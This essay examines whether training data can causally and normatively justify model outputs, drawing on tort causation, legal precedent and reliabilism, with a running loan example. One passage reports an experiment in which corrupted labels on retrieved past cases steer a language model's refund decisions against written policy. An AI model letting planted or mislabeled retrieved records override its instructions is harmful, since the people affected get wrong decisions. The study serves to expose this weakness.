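The first deletion lowers the score by about 0.044 and the second by about 0.056, because each record has more influence when fewer remain. Gunn's method tries to keep this kind of interaction. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) expect the same problem in image generators, because groups of training images affect a model through shared features.

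Deleting any one of the ten fixed records still changes the score, so only the decision is overdetermined. If the lender used many more records, a single deletion would have a tiny effect. With 6,000 defaulters among 10,000 borrowers, the score is still 0.6, and deleting one defaulter lowers it by only 0.00004. For n records, the change is about 0.4/n, which is itself an inverse power law. The score still depends entirely on the records, since the lender calculates it from nothing else.

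Simple averaging could therefore produce attribution decay, so the decay is not surprising in itself. Removing a constant share of the data does not rule out this explanation if that share is random. A random tenth of a large loan file has almost the same default rate as the rest, so removing it would barely change the score either. Dai and Gifford add evidence that something similar happens in image generators, whose outputs are far more complicated than an average.

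### Causes that are not decisive alone

Legal theorists needed a better test than but-for long before image generators existed. If two careless campers start separate fires that merge and destroy a house, the but-for test would let each escape blame by pointing to the other. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed an alternative, which Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, developed into the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set").

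As Halpern (2014) states the test in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, an event A is a cause of B if A belongs to a set of events that all actually occurred, the set is sufficient for B, and the set without A is not. A must therefore be necessary for the set to be sufficient, but B might have occurred without A. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) notes that Wright calls this weak necessity, as opposed to the strong necessity of the but-for test.

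In the loan example, any five of the defaulters are sufficient for a refusal. Even if the file also includes all four borrowers who repaid, the score is 5/9, and adding the sixth defaulter could only raise it. Four defaulters are not sufficient, because 4/8 is not above the threshold. Each defaulter is therefore a necessary member of a sufficient set of five and counts as a cause of the refusal. The borrowers who repaid do not count as causes, because removing them from a set of records never prevents a refusal. This is a clear improvement on ranking the records by size of influence, which put those four borrowers first.

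The main objection to the NESS test is that "sufficient" has no clear definition. Halpern discusses one of Wright's own cases, in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Poisoning and drinking the tea seem sufficient for Pamela's death, which would make Claire a cause of it. Wright answers that the set must also include the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that Pamela dies whether or not this condition holds, so the set was just as sufficient without it. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) consider a natural fix, requiring the set to be *causally* sufficient, but they object that this defines causation in terms of itself.

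The eleventh-closest borrower in the lookup raises the same difficulty as Claire. His default could have completed a sufficient set, but the lender never counted it. Halpern's 2015 definition of actual causation, meaning the causes of a particular event, handles such cases by considering what happened along the way. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. When testing whether Suzy's throw was a cause, we can hold other facts as they actually were, including the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. The bottle would then not have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw does not qualify as a cause, whichever facts we hold fixed.

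The same reasoning applies to the lookup. If we hold fixed that the lender did not count the eleventh borrower, deleting one of the six defaulters lowers the score to 5/9. That defaulter is therefore a cause of the 0.6 score, even though deleting the record and searching again would leave the score unchanged.

For the ten fixed records, Halpern's definition gives a slightly different result from the NESS test. No single deletion reverses the refusal, so no single defaulter is a cause of it. Each pair of defaulters is a cause, and each defaulter is part of a cause. Halpern likewise treats the match and the lightning together as the cause of the forest fire. *Causes and Explanations*, by contrast, sets out the original definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl, which counts each of two arsonists' matches as a cause when either alone would have been enough.

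All of Halpern's definitions depend on a model of the situation, which includes a choice of what could have been different. So far, the alternative to a default has been a missing record. If the alternative is instead a record that the borrower repaid, the refusal is not overdetermined, because a single correction reverses it, as with the clerk's mistake. Dai and Gifford's result also concerns missing images, so it doesn't show that altering an image, for example by giving it a wrong caption, would have as little effect.

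### How thin responsibility gets

Being a cause does not come in degrees, but responsibility may. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure it by how much else would have to change before the outcome depended on a given cause. If the smallest number of other changes is k, the degree of responsibility is:

1/(k + 1)

A candidate who wins 11 votes to 0 would still have won if one supporter had switched sides. Five supporters would have to switch before any remaining vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. At 1,001 votes to 0, the degree is 1/501. In the loan example, the lender has to delete one other defaulter before a given defaulter becomes decisive, so each of the six defaulters has a degree of 1/2.

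With 10,000 records and the same default rate, the lender would have to delete 2,000 defaulters to reverse the refusal, so each defaulter's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2,000. For a file of n records the degree is 5/n, another inverse power law. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, then, a single defaulter's record matters less and less as the file grows, but it always has some responsibility. The degrees are not shares of a whole, so they need not add up to 1. They total 3 both for six defaulters with a degree of 1/2 each and for 6,000 with a degree of 1/2,000 each. The total stays the same as the file grows, but it is spread over more records.

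Halpern mentions another possible formula, which falls exponentially with the number of changes and would give each defaulter in the large file almost nothing. The choice between such formulas seems to depend on their intended use. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, so they do not present their measure as one of moral responsibility. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, also treats causation as separate from who is legally responsible and who finally has to pay.

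These accounts support the claim that training examples cause an output even when none is decisive, but they give much less support for singling out one example. An artist whose degree of responsibility for an image is one in a million is a cause of it in the same sense as a million others.

For justification, however, influence spread thinly across many examples can be a good sign. A default rate based on 10,000 comparable borrowers is much better evidence than one based on ten, because it depends little on any one of them. If a refusal depends on a single record, the lender can trace it easily but will find it hard to defend. Likewise, a chatbot's answer about the diameter of the moon is better supported if many independent sources agree on the figure. If a thousand websites copied the same mistake, removing any one of them would also make little difference, but the copies would add no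 support.

### Groups and sources

A single wrong record in a file of 10,000 gives the applicant little to complain about. But suppose one data supplier provided 2,000 of the default records. Deleting all of this supplier's data leaves 4,000 defaulters among 8,000 borrowers, and the applicant gets her loan. The supplier is decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1, although each of its records has a degree of only 1/2,000. The same can happen in Halpern's elections, where a voter who controls a block of eight votes can decide a result that none of the eight votes would have decided alone.

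Murata and colleagues estimate such effects for image generators. Their method, GUDA, asks how well a model would account for a generated image if it had never learned from a whole group of training images, such as an artistic style. Instead of retraining without each group, GUDA starts from the finished model and trains it a little further, so that it behaves as if the group had been missing. A second part of the training objective keeps its predictions on all the other data close to what they were. The influence of the group is then:

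(fit of the full model) − (fit of the model without the group)

Here "fit" is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the image. The researchers prepare one altered model per group and can reuse these models for every new image. On the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10, GUDA was about a hundred times faster than retraining. It was also better at identifying the main contributing group than methods based on resemblance or on scores for single examples. In the tests on artistic style, the retrained models used for comparison started from an already trained generator, so they kept anything that generator had learned about a style.

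Removing training examples in groups does not eliminate overdetermination. Two similar styles may be able to substitute for each other, in which case a method that leaves out one group at a time will underrate both. Dai and Gifford's results suggest that a single person or artist is often too small a group. According to Kaptur, six of their ensembles removed every picture of one person at a time and two removed every work by one artist, and the decay still appeared. In a model trained on 50,000 artworks, removing everything by the painter Thomas Jones left one image essentially unchanged.

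Larger groups of training examples are more likely to make a difference, but an individual can learn less from them. An image probably does depend on landscape painting as a whole, but that finding does little for any one landscape painter. In the loan example, the supplier's records are a useful group because somebody is answerable for them and could have made the same mistake in all of them. A group of 2,000 random defaulters would make just as much difference, but nobody could learn much from it.

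### Training stages

Developers can also divide training by time. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask which stage of development is accountable for a model's behaviour, for example whether a racial bias arose in pretraining or in later fine-tuning. They define a stage's effect as the difference between the finished model's performance and the performance it would have had without that stage's updates but with all the other stages. A typical model has only a few stages, so their effects do not shrink as the training data grows.

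The formal accounts of responsibility inspired this work, but Zhang and colleagues consider them hard to apply to something as large as neural network training. They estimate the effect of each update without retraining, following it through the later updates to the end of training, and add up these estimates to get the effect of a stage. In their experiments, the method identified stages in which image classifiers and toxic-text detectors had learned misleading correlations.

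Adding up the updates carries the same risk as adding up the two defaulters, and the risk is presumably greater for a stage with many thousands of updates than for one with a few. Under the definition, an early stage's score also includes the effects of whatever later stages built on it. If a lender trains a model on national credit data and then on its own customers' data, skipping the first stage could ruin the model even if the applicant was refused because of a mistake in the second. An auditor can use a stage score to decide where to start looking, but still has to find out what went wrong there.

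### Memorised outputs

A model has memorised a training image if it can reproduce the image almost exactly. Kaptur reports that commercial image generators produce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs, and such outputs are the clearest exception to attribution decay. To generate an ordinary portrait, the model needs only what thousands of portraits have in common, so it can do without any one of them. A near-copy also contains details peculiar to one work, which the model could have learned only from pictures of that work.

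The exception therefore applies to the work rather than to any particular file. A famous painting may appear in the training data as hundreds of photographs, crops and parodies, and deleting one of them will probably change nothing. Yavuz asked Dai whether a generator could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if all of Hockney's work were removed. Dai called the case speculative but thought it possible if traces of the painting remained elsewhere in the data. To test whether a model memorised the painting, a researcher would have to remove all these traces at once.

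Developers often delete duplicate images from training data to reduce memorisation. If Dai and Gifford are right about redundancy, deleting duplicates could also make the remaining images easier to trace, because each would have fewer substitutes.

Resemblance is a fairly good guide to the source of a near-copy, but a poor guide to the sources of most other images. Kaptur reports that in models trained on tens of thousands of images, the most similar training image was almost never the one whose removal had the greatest effect. When a chatbot gives a memorised answer, the user can check the document it repeats. If that document is wrong, the answer is wrong too, even if it has been traced exactly.

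## Training examples as precedents

Courts justify decisions by citing past ones. A judge deciding whether a contract is valid looks for earlier cases with similar facts and usually has to follow those decided by a higher court. A labelled training example resembles a decided case because it also pairs facts with an outcome, such as an applicant's income and debts with a loan officer's decision. If the resemblance is close enough, a training example could be a normative reason for an output as well as one of its causes.

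### The analogy with case law

Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judging and AI have the same structure. A judge looks for patterns in past cases and extends them to a new one, and a language model extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt. When past cases support more than one answer, judges choose between them by considering justice or policy. Developers similarly train models to follow principles such as fairness, because the answer that best fits the data is not always a good one.

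One of Caputo's examples shows a limit of the analogy. The most likely continuation of a prompt might be a recipe for anthrax, which developers train models not to give. A judge who follows precedent has at least some justification for the result, but a model's fidelity to its training text does nothing to justify the recipe. Most of that text, such as a fairy tale that can teach a model to continue "Once upon a" with "time", doesn't record decisions.

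Precedent also binds judges, who sometimes have to follow decisions they disagree with and make a legal mistake if they ignore a binding case. Training data does not bind a model in this way, so a model that departs from a bad training example has not made a mistake of any kind. The analogy is much stronger for labelled records of one type of decision, such as a lender's past refusals and approvals.

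### The a fortiori rule

The philosopher John Horty's widely used theory of precedential constraint describes when past decisions settle a new case. In its simpler version, the result model, a precedent forces its outcome in a new case if every relevant difference between the two makes the new case at least as strong for that outcome. Prakken and Ratsma, in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, apply this a fortiori reasoning to machine learning by treating the training data as a collection of decided cases.

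Suppose a lender considers only income and debt. It properly refused a past applicant who earned £30,000 a year and owed £10,000. That precedent forces a refusal whenever:

new income ≤ £30,000 and new debt ≥ £10,000

A new applicant who earns £28,000 and owes £12,000 meets both conditions. The lender can argue:

1. Refusing the past applicant was right.
2. A lower income and a higher debt each count in favour of refusal.
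3. The new applicant has a lower income and a higher debt, and does not differ from the past one in any other relevant way.

Therefore, refusing the new applicant is right too.

Here the past case does count in favour of the refusal. But the argument depends on premises 1 and 2, which are claims about good lending, not about how anyone trained a model.

The rule also differs from judging by similarity. An applicant who earns £30,100 and owes £9,900 is almost identical to the past applicant, but she is slightly better off on both counts, so the precedent does not force a refusal. It does force the refusal of someone who earns £5,000 and owes £90,000, although that person has little in common with the past applicant.

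With more features, the new case has to be at least as strong on every one of them, so someone must first decide which outcome each feature favours. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge, statistics or both in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*. In their example, about the risk that a convict will reoffend, being young, having many prior offences and being male all favour a high-risk rating. Men may well reoffend more often, but statistics cannot settle the legal and moral question of whether a defendant's sex may count against him. Correlations can also mislead about the facts. Prakken and Ratsma, who relied on them, imagine data in which purple mushrooms tend to be edible, although purple is a sign of edibility only in large mushrooms.

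### Conflicts and distinctions

A precedent on the other side can block the argument. Suppose the lender's files contain a second past applicant:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First past applicant | £30,000 | £10,000 | Refused |
| Second past applicant | £25,000 | £15,000 | Approved |
| New applicant | £28,000 | £12,000 | ? |

The new applicant is better off than the second one on both counts, so the same rule also forces the lender to approve her. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) discusses a similar conflict and concludes that the facts alone leave the answer uncertain. The lender created the problem before she applied, by approving someone who was worse off than a person it had refused. In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) prove that two precedents can force opposite outcomes in a new case only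 if they already conflict with each other.

Real data often contains conflicts. In three datasets, Prakken and Ratsma found that they affected about 1% of mushrooms, 20% of admissions decisions and 52% of records showing whether a company's customers had stayed or left. Their explanation is that biology determines which mushrooms are edible and admissions officers share many values, whereas customers in similar circumstances can want very different things.

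Lawyers can also distinguish a precedent by pointing to a relevant difference that makes the new case weaker. If the new applicant owed only £8,000, the first precedent would no longer force a refusal. The lender might answer that her lower income outweighs her lower debt. Van Woerkom and colleagues call this compensation. In their example, a court rated a 45-year-old with four prior offences high-risk. A 50-year-old with five is older, which counts towards a lower risk, but the extra offence might make up for the difference in age. A rule about how much one feature outweighs another has to come from outside the records, as does any feature they leave out, such as a relative's offer to guarantee the loan.

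### Grounds and authority

A useful precedent must be relevantly similar to the new case, and no equally strong precedent should support the opposite outcome. It also needs a correct or authoritative outcome and, ideally, stated reasons for it, but training examples often lack both.

A precedent can apply to more cases when the judge states the grounds for the decision. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes Horty's other account, the reason model, in which a precedent includes the considerations that the judge found sufficient for the outcome. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) gives the example of an American court that accepted the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade as a trade secret, although others could easily have duplicated it. The drink was a unique product, but the court did not rely on this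 in its reasoning, so an opponent could not distinguish a later case merely because its product was ordinary.

A label such as "refused" records a decision without the reasons for it. Suppose a loan officer refused an applicant who had a low income, high debt and a steady job. If the officer wrote that the debt alone was enough to refuse the loan, the lender could cite the case as a precedent for refusing someone with the same debt and job but an average income. With only the label, nobody can tell whether the refusal also depended on the low income.

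A ruling's force also depends on which court made it. In England and Wales, the Supreme Court's decisions bind the courts below it, while county court decisions bind no other court. Di Florio and colleagues explain that a precedent stops binding once a court with the power to overrule it does so, and that a decision made in ignorance of a binding precedent does not bind later courts. Such rules can settle which of two conflicting precedents to follow. Training data usually has no such rules, so a trainee's label counts as much as an expert's, and old decisions stay in the data after the policy changes. Van Woerkom (2024), in *A Fortiori Case Based Reasoning From Theory to Data*, notes that training examples typically serve as a "gold standard" for the model, but developers can treat labels this way whether or not they are reliable.

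A label's authority depends on what it records. The ten records behind the original loan refusal show defaults and repayments, which are events, not decisions, so they can be evidence of risk but aren't precedents. One borrower's default doesn't justify refusing everyone who is worse off, because that borrower may have been unlucky. The lender would need a default rate for its a fortiori argument. If too many people with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000 default, the lender can expect at least as high a default rate among people who earn less and owe more.

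Past loan officers' refusals are decisions, and a lender may want its staff to follow them for consistency. But a wrong refusal does not justify another one. In law, a wrong decision may still bind later judges, partly because people need to rely on what courts have decided. Loan officers have no comparable authority over applicants. Consistency probably helps the applicant more than the lender, since she can ask why it approved someone worse off.

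Annotators' labels have the most authority when the question is what their own community thinks. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested this with three communities on the discussion site Reddit and two demographic groups. People or language models looked up similar past decisions, picked out those that applied, and followed them. In four of the five groups, this matched the group's judgments better than written guidelines did, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models. The improvement was significant only when the precedents were binding. A community has some right to decide whether a comment breaks its own norms, but that authority does not extend to predictions such as whether a borrower will repay a loan.

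### A precedent the model never saw

The a fortiori rule compares the facts and outcomes of two cases, regardless of how anyone reached the new decision. A precedent can therefore justify a model's decision without having influenced it, even if the model never saw the precedent. Similarly, an appeal court can uphold a judgment by citing a case that the trial judge overlooked.

Prakken and Ratsma's method takes advantage of this. It needs only the training data and the model's outputs, and it defends each output through an imaginary debate between two lawyers. The first cites the past case with the fewest relevant differences. The second points out a relevant difference or cites a case with the opposite outcome, and the first then tries to show that the difference doesn't matter. Suppose the model predicts that the owner of a trade secret will win a lawsuit. The first lawyer cites a case in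 which a rival deceived the owner to get the secret. The second objects that there was no deception this time, and the first replies that the rival bribed an employee, which is just as improper.

Bench-Capon points out that the method also produces a much weaker reply: the secret in the earlier case was available elsewhere and this one is not, which makes up for the missing deception. The user has to know enough about trade secrets to choose between the two replies.

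Prakken and Ratsma say that such a debate shows the assumptions under which the output would be justified, not how the model reached it. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, also tried replacing the labelled training data with the model's own earlier predictions, so the cited cases need not have been used to train the model. However, earlier predictions are poor precedents unless someone has checked them. They can show that the model is consistent, but it may have made the same mistake every time.

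### Justification or rationalisation

One could object that a lender is only rationalising if it cites a case that did not affect its model's output. Like Barry, who expected an A because he hoped for one, the lender would have a good reason for its decision but would not have based the decision on it.

This objection is correct about the model but not about the decision. If a sound precedent requires the lender to refuse a loan, the applicant should not have got it, whatever happened inside the model. The precedent may still not show that the lender considered her case properly.

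The objection is stronger in practice, because the lender can choose which case to cite. In Prakken and Ratsma's full datasets, the average case had between 77 and 106 precedents equally good by their definition. Van Woerkom and colleagues reduced this to between two and six with a stricter definition, which they admit is still somewhat ad hoc.

Finding a good precedent is also weak evidence that a prediction is right. Prakken and Ratsma checked how often a model's prediction had a precedent with no relevant differences. For admissions, 95% of correct predictions and 69% of incorrect ones had such a precedent. For the full customer dataset, 97% of correct predictions and 94% of incorrect ones did. If a customer model is right 80% of the time, finding such a precedent raises the chance that a prediction is right by less than one percentage point. Searching for precedents that support the opposite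 outcome is more informative. The best customer model scored 0.89 on cases without conflicting precedents and 0.72 on cases with them, on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to adding a separate system to explain a black-box model. If the second system were as accurate as the model, it could replace the model, and if it is less accurate, it may distract people from correct predictions. Prakken and Ratsma answer that their system makes no predictions and only argues for those of the model. This answers Rudin but worsens the worry about rationalisation, because they prove that the side defending the prediction can always win the debate, given a suitable past case and enough permitted replies. Winning is then no evidence for the prediction, and the debate's value depends on whether someone checks the assumptions made in it.

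Whether the model follows the precedent also matters for later applicants. A model that was right to refuse one applicant, but did so for an irrelevant reason, may approve someone worse off the next day.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) showed in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* that neural networks can decide legal cases correctly without learning the rules behind them. They generated artificial cases from known rules, so every label was correct and they knew the grounds for it.

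One set of cases concerned a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The benefit has six conditions, including a minimum age (60 for women and 65 for men) and a distance rule (under 50 miles for in-patients, and at least 50 for out-patients). Steging and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on 2,400 cases, half of them eligible, and repeated the process 50 times. The networks classified about 99% of ordinary test cases correctly. The researchers then tested individual conditions, using cases in which only the condition being tested could fail. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 53% for age and to 50% for distance, about the same as guessing.

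The networks could ignore these conditions because most ineligible people in the training data failed several conditions at once. In the 1993 study that this work repeated, checking only four of the six conditions classified 99% of cases correctly. When Steging and colleagues trained the simplest network on cases in which every ineligible person failed exactly one condition, it scored about 86% on both special tests. With 50,000 such cases, it scored at least 97%.

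They found a similar problem with the actual Dutch law on compensation for wrongful acts, which they reduced to ten yes-or-no facts and 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on about 35% of these cases scored 98% to 99% on ordinary tests. But the largest networks mostly failed to apply the condition that the act must be attributable to the person. In 87.5% of the test cases that failed only this condition, these networks still predicted that the person had to pay.

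These results make the charge of rationalisation more concrete. Suppose a benefit network correctly refuses a woman of 50 who is too young to qualify and also has too much capital. An official could justify the refusal by citing a woman of 55 from the training data who was also too young. But if the network ignores age, it might well have paid the 50-year-old if she had had less capital. The precedent is sound, but the network has not learned the rule it illustrates.

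Steging and colleagues found this out without tracing any output to a training example. They compare their method to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time. A lender could similarly invent applicants slightly worse off than one it properly refused in the past, and check that its model refuses them all. This seems to answer the charge of rationalisation better than an attribution score does, because an example can influence an output through features other than those that make it a good precedent. But the lender has to know which rule the model should follow.

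### When the cited case is the case used

Some models decide by looking up past cases, so the lender can cite the same cases the model used. The lender's original search for the ten closest borrowers works this way and is called a nearest-neighbour model. Other models compare each input with a few prototypes, which are typical examples chosen or constructed during training. The lender can truthfully cite a prototype as part of the decision if it is a real training example, but if it is an average of many examples, there is no past case to cite.

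Prakken and Ratsma also mention "twin systems", which pair a neural network with a case-based model that works from the same data. The case-based model uses the cases it cites, but the network may not.

Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, built a classifier that decides entirely from past cases. It starts from a default outcome. A relevant past case can override the default, and a more specific case can override that one. On records of American defendants, the classifier predicted reoffending with about 66% accuracy, compared with 67% for decision trees, a standard method that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no tests. On artificial benefit cases, both methods were right more than 99% of the time. These results suggest that deciding by past cases may reduce accuracy only slightly for data in simple tables.

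But using a case does not make it a good precedent. The applicant's ten closest borrowers may include a defaulter who earned slightly less than she does and owed slightly more. His default would then raise her score, but she can distinguish his case because she is better off on both counts. The lookup counts him the same as a defaulter who was better off than she is.

Language models can also use past cases directly if a program retrieves similar ones and adds them to the prompt. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the recorded decisions are wrong. In one example, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six attempts. When the researchers added three weaker claims marked as denied, it never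 approved the refund, and when they marked the same three as approved, it always did.

Across 65 such requests, most of them close calls, changing the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Telling the model not to rely on past decisions only reduced the increase to 29 points. Four of the seven models tested followed the labels in this way, but the largest Claude and GPT models did not.

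DeepSeek's decisions partly fit the a fortiori rule. It approved 52% of requests without past cases, 77% after weaker claims marked as approved, and 6% after stronger claims marked as denied. In both conditions with past cases, the model moved towards the outcome that the rule roughly forces. When the stronger claims were marked as approved, the rule didn't force either outcome, but approval fell from 52% to 40%, perhaps because those claims showed what the request lacked.

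But the labels that force an outcome here are wrong, because the written policy called for denying the weaker claims and approving the stronger ones. When Yao and colleagues reversed every label in a database of past cases, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 25 points towards the wrong labels. The model had used the cases that a user would see cited, but their outcomes did not justify its decisions.

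## Reliable sources and track records as justification

Some philosophers think a belief's causal history determines whether it is justified. Reliabilists think this depends on whether the process that produced the belief was reliable. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) understood reliability as a tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Perception and good reasoning are usually reliable in this sense, while wishful thinking and guesswork are not. Reliabilism also explains why a true belief can be unjustified. If someone comes to believe a complicated mathematical truth through confused reasoning, the belief could not be false, but it is unjustified because of how it was produced.

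Goldman called this a "Historical or Genetic" theory. On this theory, people can be justified in believing something without being able to say why. If someone learned from a good source that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 and has since forgotten the source, the belief is still justified. A neural network also keeps no record of which examples taught it what, but on a view like Goldman's, that alone would not count against believing its answers.

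Reasoning needs a more careful rule, because even perfect reasoning can lead to false conclusions if it starts from false beliefs. Goldman therefore requires that reasoning mostly lead from true beliefs to true conclusions, and that the starting beliefs themselves be justified. Similarly, a sound training procedure produces bad scores when applied to bad records. Attribution can lead a developer to those records, but it cannot test the procedure.

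### Trusting an algorithm

*Grounds for trust* (2019) applied reliabilism to computer simulations, which involve more steps than anybody could check. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the idea to machine learning, arguing that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. Durán compares this to trusting a microscope. Its makers relied on the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can reject a bad observation. The corresponding evidence for an algorithm includes its technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and its standing among researchers, none of which requires tracing an output to training data.

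According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020), most people who rely on machine learning already accept something like this. An expert birdwatcher can recognise a flycatcher without being able to explain how, and we believe them anyway. A well-trained image classifier seems to deserve the same trust, at least for birds like those in its training data.

A good track record can still mislead. Durán discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It correctly classified about 95% of roughly 1,850 identity photographs. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result was not simply overfitting. Durán nevertheless argues that the network's output does not justify believing that someone is a criminal, because facial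 features are no basis for that belief and developers can inflate accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

A reliabilist may not be able to say this. If the network stayed 95% accurate on new faces from many places, it would be reliable in the ordinary sense. But Durán also doubts that it would stay accurate on larger and more varied data, which seems the better objection. For Durán, reliability is a propensity to be right over a suitable range of cases, and past successes are only evidence of it. Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which find water by the polarised light it reflects. Oil polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck.

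### What a trace adds to a track record

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its track record covers the applicants it approved and provides little evidence about those it refused. It cannot directly measure how often its refusals are right unless it sometimes lends to people it would normally turn away.

A trace could provide some indirect evidence. Goldman points out that a varied sample justifies a conclusion about a population better than a narrow one does. The ten borrowers closest to the applicant might all have incomes within £1,000 of hers. But if the lender has few customers like her, their incomes might differ from hers by £20,000, and average accuracy would then be a poor guide to her case.

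For a neural network, a few very high influence scores can be a warning sign. In Koh and Liang's hospital experiment, four children's records dominated the trace of a wrong prediction about another child. That trace would have been a reason to distrust the prediction, however accurate the model was for adults. But influence spread evenly over thousands of records is much weaker evidence that an output is right, because the records may all contain the same mistake. A trace therefore seems more useful for weakening a justification based on reliability than for providing one.

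### The generality problem

Reliabilists also have to specify which process must be reliable. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) imagine Smith recognising a maple tree through a window. Smith is using vision, which is generally reliable, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, which is perhaps more reliable, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the glass), which is unreliable. Smith's belief came from all of these processes, so we can't use reliabilism to decide whether it is justified until we choose which one counts.

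Goldman had already noticed the difficulty. If we describe a process so narrowly that it happens only once, its success rate is either 0% or 100%. Conee and Feldman asked for a general rule for choosing the right description that gives plausible verdicts and doesn't secretly rely on how good the believer's evidence is. They examined rules based on common sense, science and context, and concluded that the prospects were "worse than bleak". According to PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, philosophers still haven't settled whether any later solution works.

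The same problem affects accuracy figures. Suppose a lender's model is correct for 90% of all borrowers, 75% of self-employed borrowers, and 55% of those in their first year of self-employment. An applicant who started her business last month belongs to all three groups. The lender would probably prefer to quote the first figure, and she would prefer the third. A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest group with enough people to measure, but somebody has to decide how many are enough and which characteristics to narrow by.

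Attribution might help with this choice. The lender could group applicants whose scores depend on much the same training records, then check how often the model was right about them. These groups would reflect how the model works instead of categories chosen in advance. Someone would still have to decide how similar two traces must be, so the generality problem would remain, but it would be harder to pick a group just because the model's accuracy for it looks good.

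### Justifying the system instead of the output

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, argue that justification should start with the system as a whole. Under their proposal, design publicity, those responsible for an algorithm would publish its goals, how they translated those goals into something measurable, how well the algorithm performs, and proof that they apply it consistently.

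One of their examples of design publicity is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The public would learn that the system's goals are safety, fairness and little disruption. They would also learn that the vendor counts letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan, a weighting that security experts would probably dispute. The disclosure would also cover the training data, such as whether it contained too few faces of some ethnic group. But design publicity requires only a general description of the data, not the examples behind a single match.

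Loi and colleagues apply the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that people's shares of goods are just if they result from just institutions. They argue that if an algorithm's goals and performance are justified and its operators apply it consistently, every decision it produces is justified, including the mistaken ones. Some mistakes are unavoidable because the necessary information does not exist, or because collecting it would cost too much or invade people's privacy.

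Loi and colleagues anticipate someone who accepts the algorithm in general but asks for an exception. Suppose a hospital allocates a scarce treatment by lottery, and an official skips the lottery for the head physician's son. This is unfair to everyone else, and if everybody could skip it, there would be no lottery. For the same reason, they are wary of models that developers keep retraining, since two people with identical files may get different decisions.

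In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) also think people can trust a model they can't explain, as long as it is reliable and justifiable. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. By contrast, an organ-allocation rule that penalises drivers of red sports cars would be easy to understand, but nobody should trust it. On one account they favour, a model is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms.

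In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues on political grounds that governments should justify the whole system in terms that the public can understand and debate. A child-protection agency, for example, might tell parents what they must change to keep their child. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them, so the explanation would give the agency more power over their lives. Attribution has a similar limitation, because parents given a list of past families in the training data would still not know why the agency uses such a system at all.

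### A prisoner refused parole

A prisoner refused parole could reasonably feel she is owed more than an accuracy figure. Suppose a risk tool assesses 1,000 prisoners, of whom 100 would reoffend if released. It recommends refusing parole to 150, of whom 70 would have reoffended. The tool is right about these 70 and about 820 of the 850 it recommends releasing, so it is 89% accurate. But 80 of its 150 refusals are mistakes, and releasing everyone would have been 90% accurate.

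This objection is about which figure to use, and design publicity can largely accommodate it. Loi and colleagues want the public to know how a system balances different kinds of error. A parole board could publish how often its refusals are wrong, as far as anyone can estimate this.

A harder objection is that none of the figures is about her. Suppose her file lists a conviction that belongs to someone else. The board has then applied a good rule consistently, but to the wrong facts. Loi and colleagues excuse the mistakes that even a justified rule will sometimes produce, but it is difficult to see how their reasoning could cover a mistake that a clerk could have corrected. She is therefore owed at least a check of her own file, as well as a defence of the rule. Smart and colleagues similarly argue that reliability can justify believing an output without morally justifying its use, and that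 high-stakes uses need robust human processes around the model.

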